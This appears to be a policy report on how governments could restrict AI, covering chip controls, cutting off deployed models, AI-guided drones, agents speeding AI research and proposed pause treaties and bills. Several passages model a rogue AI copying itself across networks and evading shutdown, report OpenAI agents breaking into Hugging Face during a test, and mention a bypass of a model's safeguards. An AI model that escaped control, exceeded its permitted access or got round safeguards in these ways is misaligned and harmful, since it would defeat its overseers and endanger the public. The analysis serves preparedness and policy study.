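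People who can't afford the hardware for frontier models can wait for smaller models to improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the test scores of frontier models within a year. That finding is more than a year old, and it relies on benchmarks, which tend to overstate what small models can do. A card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 48 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A model that size can store fewer facts than one with a trillion parameters, and a good score on short questions doesn't show that it can carry out a long task reliably.

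People can also run a large model at home more slowly but much more cheaply. Sokhansanj describes software that keeps only part of a mixture-of-experts model on the graphics card and the rest in ordinary memory. For the one-terabyte model, the computer has to read about 50 gigabytes of weights per token, so memory that delivers 400 gigabytes a second would allow eight tokens a second. That is almost 700,000 tokens a day, and nobody outside the house can see the model running.

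### How much time denial buys

Measures against production only buy time, as critics often point out, but how much time depends greatly on whom they slow down.

Suppose a government cuts off one rival's chips, so that the rival needs two years instead of six months to match a new American model. If nobody else publishes a comparable model, the cutoff delays the rival by 18 months. But if somebody publishes one after eight months, the rival downloads it, and the delay is only two months. The rival catches up by whichever remaining route is fastest, whether that is open release, theft, distillation or its own work. Measured lags suggest that for most abilities this takes between four months and a year.

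A rival that has obtained a model still has too few chips to use it widely, and it can't train a better one. Measures against production therefore limit the scale of a rival's AI use for much longer than they prevent it from gaining any particular ability.

Chinese developers have made the strongest open-weight models of 2026, including Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM series. If controls on China's chip supply slow these developers, the controls also delay access to stronger open-weight models for everyone else, including criminals in countries that export rules don't cover. This effect would disappear if an American company released an equally capable open-weight model.

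Slowing the leaders works differently, because followers rely on them. If every frontier developer stopped for a year, followers would catch up to the last published models and then have to pay for their own experiments. If only the American developers stopped, they would lose their lead fairly soon, and their pause might then no longer slow anyone else. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

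The value of a few months' lag depends on how people use it. UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Software companies can fix many weaknesses in six months, but a hospital that depends on old equipment or a power company with controls from the 1990s may need years.

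The time can also be shorter than the lag. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A company that finds a flaw early loses that advantage if it is slow to deliver the fix.

The largest recent jump in hacking ability came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open-weight models still trail by six or seven months, one with similar abilities was due in October or November. UK AISI warned in July that the earlier lag does not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat a jump that large, and Kimi K3 did not repeat it. But organisations that planned to repair their systems before open-weight models caught up should assume that most of that time has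 passed.

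## Acting against AI systems already in use

Most of the harm AI does today comes from finished models. A gang that writes scam messages with a chatbot already has the model it needs, and so does an army whose drones recognise vehicles. Stopping chip production would take a long time to affect either, because the chips already installed would keep running, whereas whoever controls the machine running a model can switch the model off in minutes.

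A government can also be more selective when it acts against systems in use. It can have one account closed or shoot down one drone, whereas stopping a chip plant also hurts phone makers and carmakers. It usually has better evidence because it is reacting to something that has already happened, while measures against production depend on a forecast of what future models will be able to do.

The main weakness of this approach is that a finished model is easy to copy, so what a government can achieve depends largely on who holds the weights.

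### Models that only the developer holds

When a developer keeps a model's weights to itself, customers have to send their requests to machines run by the developer or its cloud partners. The developer can therefore block a country or a customer, or refuse a single request.

AI companies can find it hard to keep a country's firms from using their models. Anthropic did not sell to customers in China, but Chinese companies kept using its models through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). In September 2025 it therefore barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or other excluded countries. A lawyer quoted in TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* called this the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American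 AI company, but expected only a modest commercial effect. An Anthropic executive estimated the effect on revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Ant Financial and ByteDance were among the companies that allegedly got around the Claude ban with overseas subsidiaries, software that hides a user's location, and cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. When a cloud company resells a model, it may know more about the final customer than the developer does, so enforcing the ban also depends on the cloud company's checks.

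Anthropic has been closing accounts and, since April 2026, asking some users for a government ID and a selfie. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that in November some users lost access after showing a Chinese passport, while others kept it. Anthropic has not said how many accounts it has closed, so outsiders can't tell how much Chinese use remains.

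Even a ban that some users evade is a nuisance to a company whose programmers rely on the model all day, because their accounts may close at any time. It does less to stop a developer who wants the model's answers for distillation, since that developer can collect them in bursts from many accounts and keep them after the accounts close.

A developer has more control over a model if it never puts it on general sale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to a small group of partners so that they could secure important software. Outsiders had no accounts that they could resell or use to collect the model's answers. Such a restriction keeps an ability scarce only until another developer builds a model that has it. Anthropic itself released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with extra safeguards, two months later.

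On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a less restricted version for trusted partners. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes this as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that to comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and it presumably had no quick way to find out which of them were American.

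The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that it was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw had uncovered only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that nobody had shown it a worrying bypass that led to harm. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but if it was right, the order removed hardly any dangerous capability and took a useful product away from everyone.

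The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Fortune (2026) noted that customers could still use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the meantime. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, held top benchmark positions among accessible models while Fable 5 was offline. It also reports that Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with one new filter, which blocks a single technique for finding software flaws. The order worked within hours, which no measure against production could have done. But the order was far from selective, and it pushed some users towards models that the US government controls less.

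The United States has no law written for such cases. The government used export rules against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would set up independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Anthropic says it supports letting the government block unsafe releases if the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

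### Models with published weights

Taking a published model off a website does not affect copies people have already downloaded. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded it and soon put copies back online. That August, the company Runway deleted its image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and other users posted a copy on the same site.

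Asking people to delete their copies would not work much better. Suppose only 100,000 people and companies hold a copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, far fewer than its monthly downloads suggest, and 99 percent of them delete it. A thousand would still have the model, and any one of them could share it with the whole world again.

A government can still make a published model harder to use. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so most of its users probably reach it through a company that hosts it. A government can order the hosting companies in its territory to stop offering the model. But companies that only rent out chips often don't know what their customers run on them, so a criminal group could rent chips and load its own copy even after the order had cut off ordinary customers.

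Some ordinary customers use AI models to defend themselves against attacks. Closed models sometimes refuse to analyse a real break-in because the records contain working attack commands. Tom's Hardware describes a security team that turned to GLM-5.2 after two Anthropic models refused to help. Criminals, who choose models without safeguards, could replace a banned model more easily than a hospital or software company that has to obey the law.

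The best time to act is before publication, when the developer still has the only copy of the model. But a government would then have to judge the model from tests, which can miss abilities that users discover later.

### AI carried on weapons

In Ukraine, both sides put AI on small attack drones because each side jams the other's radio links. A pilot picks a target while the link still works, and a small vision model on the drone steers it for the last few hundred metres. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, a unit needs one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten.

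Russia's V2U drone depends even less on a pilot. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said the V2U can search for and choose its own targets, and that it uses a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. The drone apparently also navigates by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures of the ground, so jamming satellite navigation might not stop it.

Jamming works well against a drone that still needs its pilot. Once the onboard model has taken over, defenders have to shoot the drone down, catch it in a net, or fool its camera. Shooting it down removes one weapon but leaves copies of the model on every other drone of that type and on the manufacturer's computers.

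A model with many copies is hard to destroy, but fooling it can be more effective because every copy makes the same mistakes. If engineers recover a drone and find that it mistakes a certain decoy for a tank, the decoy should work against every drone with the same software until the manufacturer updates it.

The case for acting on production is stronger for these weapons than for data centres. Ukraine reported making about two million drones in 2024, or more than 5,000 a day, and an attack drone is destroyed when it hits its target. Armies therefore use up their stocks quickly, as Germany did with its fuel in 1944, and a cut in the supply of drones or their parts would affect fighting at the front within weeks or months. Limits on frontier training would make almost no difference, because a model that recognises vehicles is tiny compared with a frontier model and many companies can train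 one.

### An AI spread across the world's networks

An AI that had copied itself onto computers around the world would be the hardest system to stop, because it would have many copies and no owner for a government to pressure. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team stopped them on its own systems (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI could end the rest of the activity at its source. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company began stopping the test runs on 19 July and later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Nobody would have that kind of control over copies on thousands of strangers' machines.

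In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI threatened the survival of humanity or the US government. Vermeer assumes the AI could keep running without people to maintain its machines, and doubts that any of the three global measures considered would work reliably.

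**An electromagnetic pulse** is the most destructive of these. A nuclear explosion in space creates a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can ruin electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

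It is also uncertain how much the pulses would damage the computers. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, and many data centres have similar protection. The power grid is more exposed, but people need it as much as the AI does, and an AI with backups or shielded robots might recover first. Other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks all the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to hold together, and would rather cut the power to particular data centres or regions if anyone could tell where the AI was.

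**Shutting down the internet** would aim to keep the AI from spreading and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop telling other networks how to reach them. Nearly all of these companies would have to act at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- The operators of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch off its central servers. Only 12 organisations run them, nine of them American and the rest in allied countries. But other servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would go on working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
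- Workers could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than a thousand of these exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, active or planned, besides satellites and private links. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection impossible in any useful time.

Even a successful network shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI running. It would also disconnect banks, hospitals, power companies and the people trying to find the AI.

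**Counter-AI tools** are the least destructive option. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the hostile AI needs. Another would find and delete copies of the hostile AI. Either kind would have to break into computers and adapt faster than the hostile AI. A built-in off switch would help people remove the tool afterwards, but the hostile AI might find and use it.

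If the makers of a hunting tool restrict it enough to be sure of controlling it, it may lose to a hostile AI with no restrictions, and if they don't, they may end up with two dangerous AIs. However, the tool could run on entire data centres while the hostile AI was limited to stolen machines. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but nobody has built one that meets these requirements.

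A single attack would probably fail because the surviving copies could multiply. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and their number doubles every week. If an operation destroys 99 percent of them, the remaining ten grow back to 1,000 in less than seven weeks. If defenders instead destroy 90 percent at the end of every week, 200 copies are left after the first week, 40 after the second and, on average, less than one after the fifth. Repeating the attack matters more than the size of the first one, as it did in the bombing of Germany's fuel plants. An electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown is nearly impossible to repeat every week, but network owners, cloud companies and police could keep searching for copies for months.

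Vermeer's results are pessimistic partly because the study leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, and plans that governments have agreed on beforehand. The study is good evidence against relying on a last-minute global remedy, but weaker evidence that a spreading AI would be unstoppable. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) urges developers to prepare rapid and flexible ways to contain their own systems.

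### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has also had people rehearse the decisions officials would face. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises called "Robot Insurgency", in which a total of 50 players acted as the president's top security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and most of the others were analysts at RAND and elsewhere.

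The game starts with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, and that they have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

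In the first half, the players' advice depended mostly on whom they suspected. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war, which might require moving forces towards Taiwan. They wanted to respond to a rogue AI by working quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so a wrong guess might start a war with the country whose help it needed most. The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of essential services.

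In all four exercises, players wanted to shut down infected machines but noted that the government was poorly equipped to do so. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers. Some players suggested physical off switches, since an AI that controlled a robot's software could ignore a command to stop. Others worried about security and civil rights if the government could disable so many privately owned machines.

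By the second half, the players were looking for ways to attack the AI, from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in every exercise considered cooperation with China vital and wanted a back channel set up in advance. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in May 2026 could serve this purpose if officials on both sides use it to plan for such an emergency.

The exercises can't show how likely such a crisis is or how well any response would work, because the designers decided beforehand that the AI would spread everywhere within a week. They are more useful for identifying what experienced officials would look for and find missing. Most of these missing resources, such as backup communications and a register of critical machines, would also help against an ordinary cyberattack by a foreign state.

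### When disabling a copy removes a capability

Disabling a copy of a model takes an ability away from its user only until the user can start another copy or switch to a different model that does the job. If a developer cuts a criminal off from a closed model, the criminal can switch to an open-weight one the same day and lose only the difference in ability between the two. That difference hardly matters for writing scam messages, but it can decide whether a hacking attack succeeds, since the best open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year in hacking.

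Someone who holds the weights can restart the model wherever there are enough free chips. A gang that needs 13 chips can rent them within hours. A state that uses 58,000 chips to run a million agents could not replace them as easily during a shortage. If it lost 20,000 of them, its model would be as capable as before, but it could run only about two thirds as many agents.

Disabling a copy of a model eliminates the model permanently only if no other copies remain and nobody can retrieve or retrain it. An unreleased model held by one developer may meet these conditions, but a published model almost never does. A short interruption is still sometimes enough to stop an attack. If a hospital's security staff stop an AI agent halfway through a break-in and fix the flaw it exploited before the night is over, the attackers may have the same model running again by morning but be unable to get back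 in the same way.

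## Running AI models as a way of producing better ones

Shutting down a running model can also delay its successor. Developers use their finished models to write code, monitor experiments and produce training data, on the same chips that serve customers. Production and deployment have become hard to tell apart at the leading AI developers, though they remain separate for a bank that runs a chatbot or an army whose drones recognise vehicles. This overlap strengthens the case for controlling chips and makes rules that cover only training runs less effective.

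### One pool of chips

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how two developers divided their spending on compute. Research includes experiments as well as final training runs.

| Developer and year | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion (69%) | $1.8 billion (31%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |

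OpenAI's 2024 figures come from press reports. Epoch AI calculated Anthropic's cost of serving customers from a reported profit margin, so that figure is rougher. The last column leaves out a lot of inference. When a developer's own staff use its models, or a model writes practice answers during training, the chips do the same work as for a customer, but the cost presumably counts as research.

AI companies can reassign chips within days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Increased use for other models offset about 85 percent of that drop, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, concludes that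 any new control on training will push chips into other uses.

Customers and researchers also compete for the same supply of tokens. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) informally estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing only three- to fourfold. A developer that loses a data centre must therefore either reduce service to customers or slow its research, and the government that caused the loss can't control which it chooses.

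### More computation for a better answer

A developer can improve a model's answers without changing its weights by using more computation on each question. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can answer the same question many times and software can then pick the most common answer.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 reports gains from training a model on its own answers and from having it answer each problem many times. DeepSeek took a model that had finished ordinary training and gave it problems whose answers software could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the training program adjusted the weights to make answers like the better ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and in this experiment the model had no worked solutions to copy. Its success rate on a hard school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 percent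 to 71 percent. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7 percent with the same weights, using about 64 times as much computation per problem.

Reinforcement learning makes inference part of producing a model. A developer that trains this way needs a lot of computing capacity to generate answers, and can probably spread that work across sites whose connections are too slow for ordinary training.

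Using AI models to produce better ones is an older idea than language models. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) cite DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself and played far better when it searched ahead through possible moves than when it relied on its trained network alone. They warn that extra computation has diminishing returns. Each equal gain in accuracy tends to require multiplying the computation by the same factor, so if one gain takes ten times as much computation, the next takes a hundred times the original amount.

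These techniques account for much of the progress in 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 percent to 25 percent within the year, largely without bigger training runs. Epoch AI finds that models trained to reason have improved two to three times as fast as others on three of four measures, with no acceleration on the fourth. It can't tell how much of the gain came from extra inference and how much from reinforcement learning, because developers adopted both within a few months. The gains were largest where a computer can check the answer, so they may be smaller in fields such as strategy or biology, where checking can take months.

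### How many workers a training cluster could run

The compute formulas for training and inference imply that a cluster that trained a model on D tokens could use it to generate about 3D tokens in the same time, if the chips were equally efficient at both tasks.

The chips used for DeepSeek-V4's main training run could generate about 99 trillion tokens with the model in the time the run took. If the run took 90 days, it would have required about 3,100 H100s at 40 percent of full speed. Over another 90 days, the same chips could generate 1.1 trillion tokens a day, enough for 110,000 AI agents working at the same time if each uses 10 million tokens a day.

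Real clusters would support fewer agents, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. During training, the whole text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of its tokens at once. During generation, the model has to finish each token before starting the next, and the chip must read the weights from memory each time. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. At two bytes and two operations per weight, an H100 handling a single conversation performs about 3.35 trillion FLOP a second, or a third of 1 percent of its peak speed.

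Operators process many conversations together so that all of them share each reading of the weights. Keeping an H100 fully busy takes about 300 conversations, and more for a mixture-of-experts model, because each conversation uses different parts of the model. But every conversation needs memory for the text so far, and agents with long inputs can fill the memory well before the chip is fully busy. Agents also leave gaps in the chip's work while they wait for a program to finish.

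| Chip speed achieved, as a share of peak | Agents at 10 million tokens a day each |
|---|---|
| 40% (as in training) | 110,000 |
| 20% | 55,000 |
| 5% | 14,000 |

The number of tokens each agent uses is as uncertain as the efficiency. If each agent used 100 million a day, every number in the table would be a tenth as large. Even so, a developer that finishes a training run immediately has the hardware to run a large workforce of agents, and the value of that workforce depends on what the agents can do.

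### What AI agents contribute to AI research

The best public figures come from the November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, 11 times as much as before.

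The agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor training runs and 72 percent of technical questions. They succeeded at only 35 percent of requests to launch a training run, 29 percent of requests to build environments for training and testing models, and 25 percent of requests to write code for serving models.

These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks they choose, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

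A success rate also doesn't measure how much agents speed up research as a whole. If agents did half of all research work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. People would also have to check the agents' work, and experiments would still wait for chips.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* applies a stricter standard to the companies' data and finds that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. This is a fair reason to doubt forecasts that treat agents as replacements for scientists. But a tool that fails half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot.

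Agents did badly when nobody could spot failures quickly. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and then stuck with unpromising approaches. The experiment covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, but the failures fit what OpenAI's own staff describe as a lack of research taste.

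The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, tried to measure the overall effect during 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cautions that the benchmark index favours tasks that are easy to check, that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the public version.

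Other evidence is mixed. Kwa (2026) calculates that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff produce implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done, provided the code is as good as before, though not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. AI has probably sped up frontier research by a useful amount, but there is too little public evidence to determine whether it has doubled the pace.

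### Why chips still matter to automated research

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. This doesn't make chips less important, because training compute was still growing, though no faster than before. Agents also need chips to operate and to test their ideas in experiments.

When OpenAI staff were asked how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent. In other words, they thought a team with agents and 70 chips would do about as well as a team with 100 chips and no such agents. They valued the agents highly, but no more than a moderate amount of extra hardware. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that experiments will remain the larger need even after AI does most of the research, with a leading developer using 35 percent of its compute for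 experiments, 20 percent for generating training data, and only 5 to 10 percent for running the AI researchers themselves.

A state that controls a rival's chip supply limits how many people the rival's AI can serve, how many agents the rival can run and how many of the agents' ideas it can test. Shutting down a large inference site could have some of the same effects if the rival used the site for research or had to replace it with chips taken from research.

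However, faster research would shorten the delay caused by a halt in chip production. If better methods halve the computing requirement every year, a lasting halt would delay a model that needs ten times today's largest training run by about 28 months. If AI doubled the pace of improvement, so that the requirement halved every six months, the delay would be about 11 months. That is a fourfold improvement a year, within the twofold to sixfold range that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite. The true delay would probably be longer, because the agents would also get no new chips during a halt.

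Access to a finished model can help a rival's AI researchers as well as its businesses. When Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from its models, it also prevents Chinese AI developers from using them for research. They can use open-weight models instead, which trail by roughly half a year. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in the seven months to October, so that lag could matter a lot. A developer that publishes a strong model's weights also gives its competitors a tool for building their next models.

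### What training thresholds miss

The EU's AI Act treats the size of a training run as a sign of danger, as did an American reporting rule, since revoked, that set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that neither imposes duties on developers based on how much computation a model uses once it is running. The Act does count some inference, because its preamble includes computation for generating synthetic training data. But it doesn't count the computation that users use for longer reasoning after release, or that agents use to research the next model.

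Developers can stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model they already have, or training a smaller one and making up for it with more inference. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons longer or tries many times.

Whether that is worth doing depends on how often the developer needs the ability. Training the smaller model in Ansari's illustration saves 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the extra reasoning takes 10²¹ FLOP per problem, or about two months on one H100 running at 20 percent of its peak speed. The developer could then solve 99,000 problems before using up the savings. A group that wanted a single weapon design would use far less compute with the smaller model, while a company with millions of customers would do better to train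 the larger one.

Legitimate developers also depart from the expected pattern. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI expects training runs to grow again. In any case, Ansari found in the earlier study of hardware controls that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' reports, which they cannot independently check.

Limits on cluster size have a similar gap. Chinese companies may rent up to about 750 H100s in one data centre without a licence, which is too few for frontier training. At 20 percent of peak speed, those chips could still run about 13,000 DeepSeek-V4 agents, each using 10 million tokens a day. The agents could do AI research, though they would need more chips elsewhere for any large experiment.

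Thresholds still help pick out models that deserve closer testing, and Ansari would keep them for that purpose. To cover what thresholds miss, regulators would need to know how developers use their models internally. OpenAI favours requiring AI companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research. Ansari also reviews 20 ways to monitor and control running models and finds that 15 could use technology already in commercial use. But none of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

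## Limiting production by agreement or defending against misuse

Some people who fear advanced AI want governments to agree to stop making it. Others expect such an agreement to fail or to concentrate power dangerously, and would rather work on protecting hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. They disagree about how fast AI will improve, how well defenders can keep up, and whether the main danger is AI that nobody controls or people who use AI to do harm.

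### Dismantling the chip supply chain

In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger proposed that governments close the advanced chip plants and get rid of existing AI chips. He thinks the plants would be easy to close because a few companies in the United States and allied countries control the main steps. Governments would compensate those companies and pay people, perhaps well above market price, to hand in unrecorded chips. The United States and China would probably have to lead, and each would need ways to check that the other was complying. Krueger sees the United States as the main obstacle because it is ahead and racing hard to build superintelligence.

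Krueger was responding to a documentary that, as he describes it, offered a choice between governments spying on everyone and terrorists killing billions of people with AI-designed weapons. He argues that a government doesn't need to watch how people use their computers if nobody has enough of the right chips. Inspectors would look for data centres, which are hard to hide. Governments might still have to monitor former chip engineers in case they secretly rebuilt the industry, but TSMC's skill belongs to the company as a team, so no single employee could take it elsewhere.

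This argument works much better for training large models than for running existing ones. If governments recovered 99 percent of the 20 million or so H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 200,000 would still be missing. Someone who gathered them all in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten weeks, but a site that large would be conspicuous. The same chips, split into groups of 16, could run 12,500 copies of a one-terabyte model in ordinary offices. Police would have to search many private buildings to find them, which is the kind of intrusion Krueger wants to avoid.

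Krueger also warns that delay weakens the plan, because there will be more chips to find and each will be able to do more. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, governments that could tolerate 200,000 missing chips would have to recover 99.6 percent after one year and 99.84 percent after two. If better training methods also halve the number of chips a dangerous project needs every year, the figures become 99.8 and 99.96 percent. Buybacks of privately owned goods are unlikely to come close to these recovery rates.

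Krueger seems too optimistic in arguing that consumers would lose little except AI because phones and laptops have hardly improved lately. The same plants make the processors for new phones and computers, which people would need as replacements even if they were no better than the old ones. Compensating the owners would also be extremely expensive, because investment in AI hardware is near $1 trillion a year.

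### Capping training runs

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would leave most chips in use but control what their owners do with them. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and let inspectors monitor it. People could keep using today's AI applications.

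The treaty would cap training computation at just over a tenth of what DeepSeek-V4's main training run used. But if better methods halved the computation needed every year, a developer could train an equally good model within the limit after little more than three years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would have much more trouble finding a few researchers working out a better training method on paper than counting chips.

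The registration threshold suits the treaty's purpose. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so anyone cheating would have to combine many small clusters. But a criminal group could run a large open-weight model on such a cluster without registering it. Scher and colleagues believe their limits would prevent superintelligence if governments adopted them immediately, but acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken the limits and that the political will does not yet exist.

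Limits could also be built into the chips themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines several such mechanisms. A chip might block computation beyond a set amount, stop working when its licence expired, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. A worldwide registry would track each chip from factory to owner, and governments would set production quotas. Experts would lower the training limit whenever tests showed that developers could reach the same performance with less computation.

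Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of this hardware is not ready. Even if it were ready, it would mostly affect new chips, and the millions already in use would take years to wear out. The registry and quotas could start much sooner, but they would require the cooperation of every country with a major chip plant.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, has similar aims. According to a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Act would permanently ban such systems and pause the development of advanced AI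 until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4's main training run would have fallen just below that threshold.

The Act would apply to systems already running as well as new ones. The department could order a company to take a dangerous system offline, modify it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their permission to operate.

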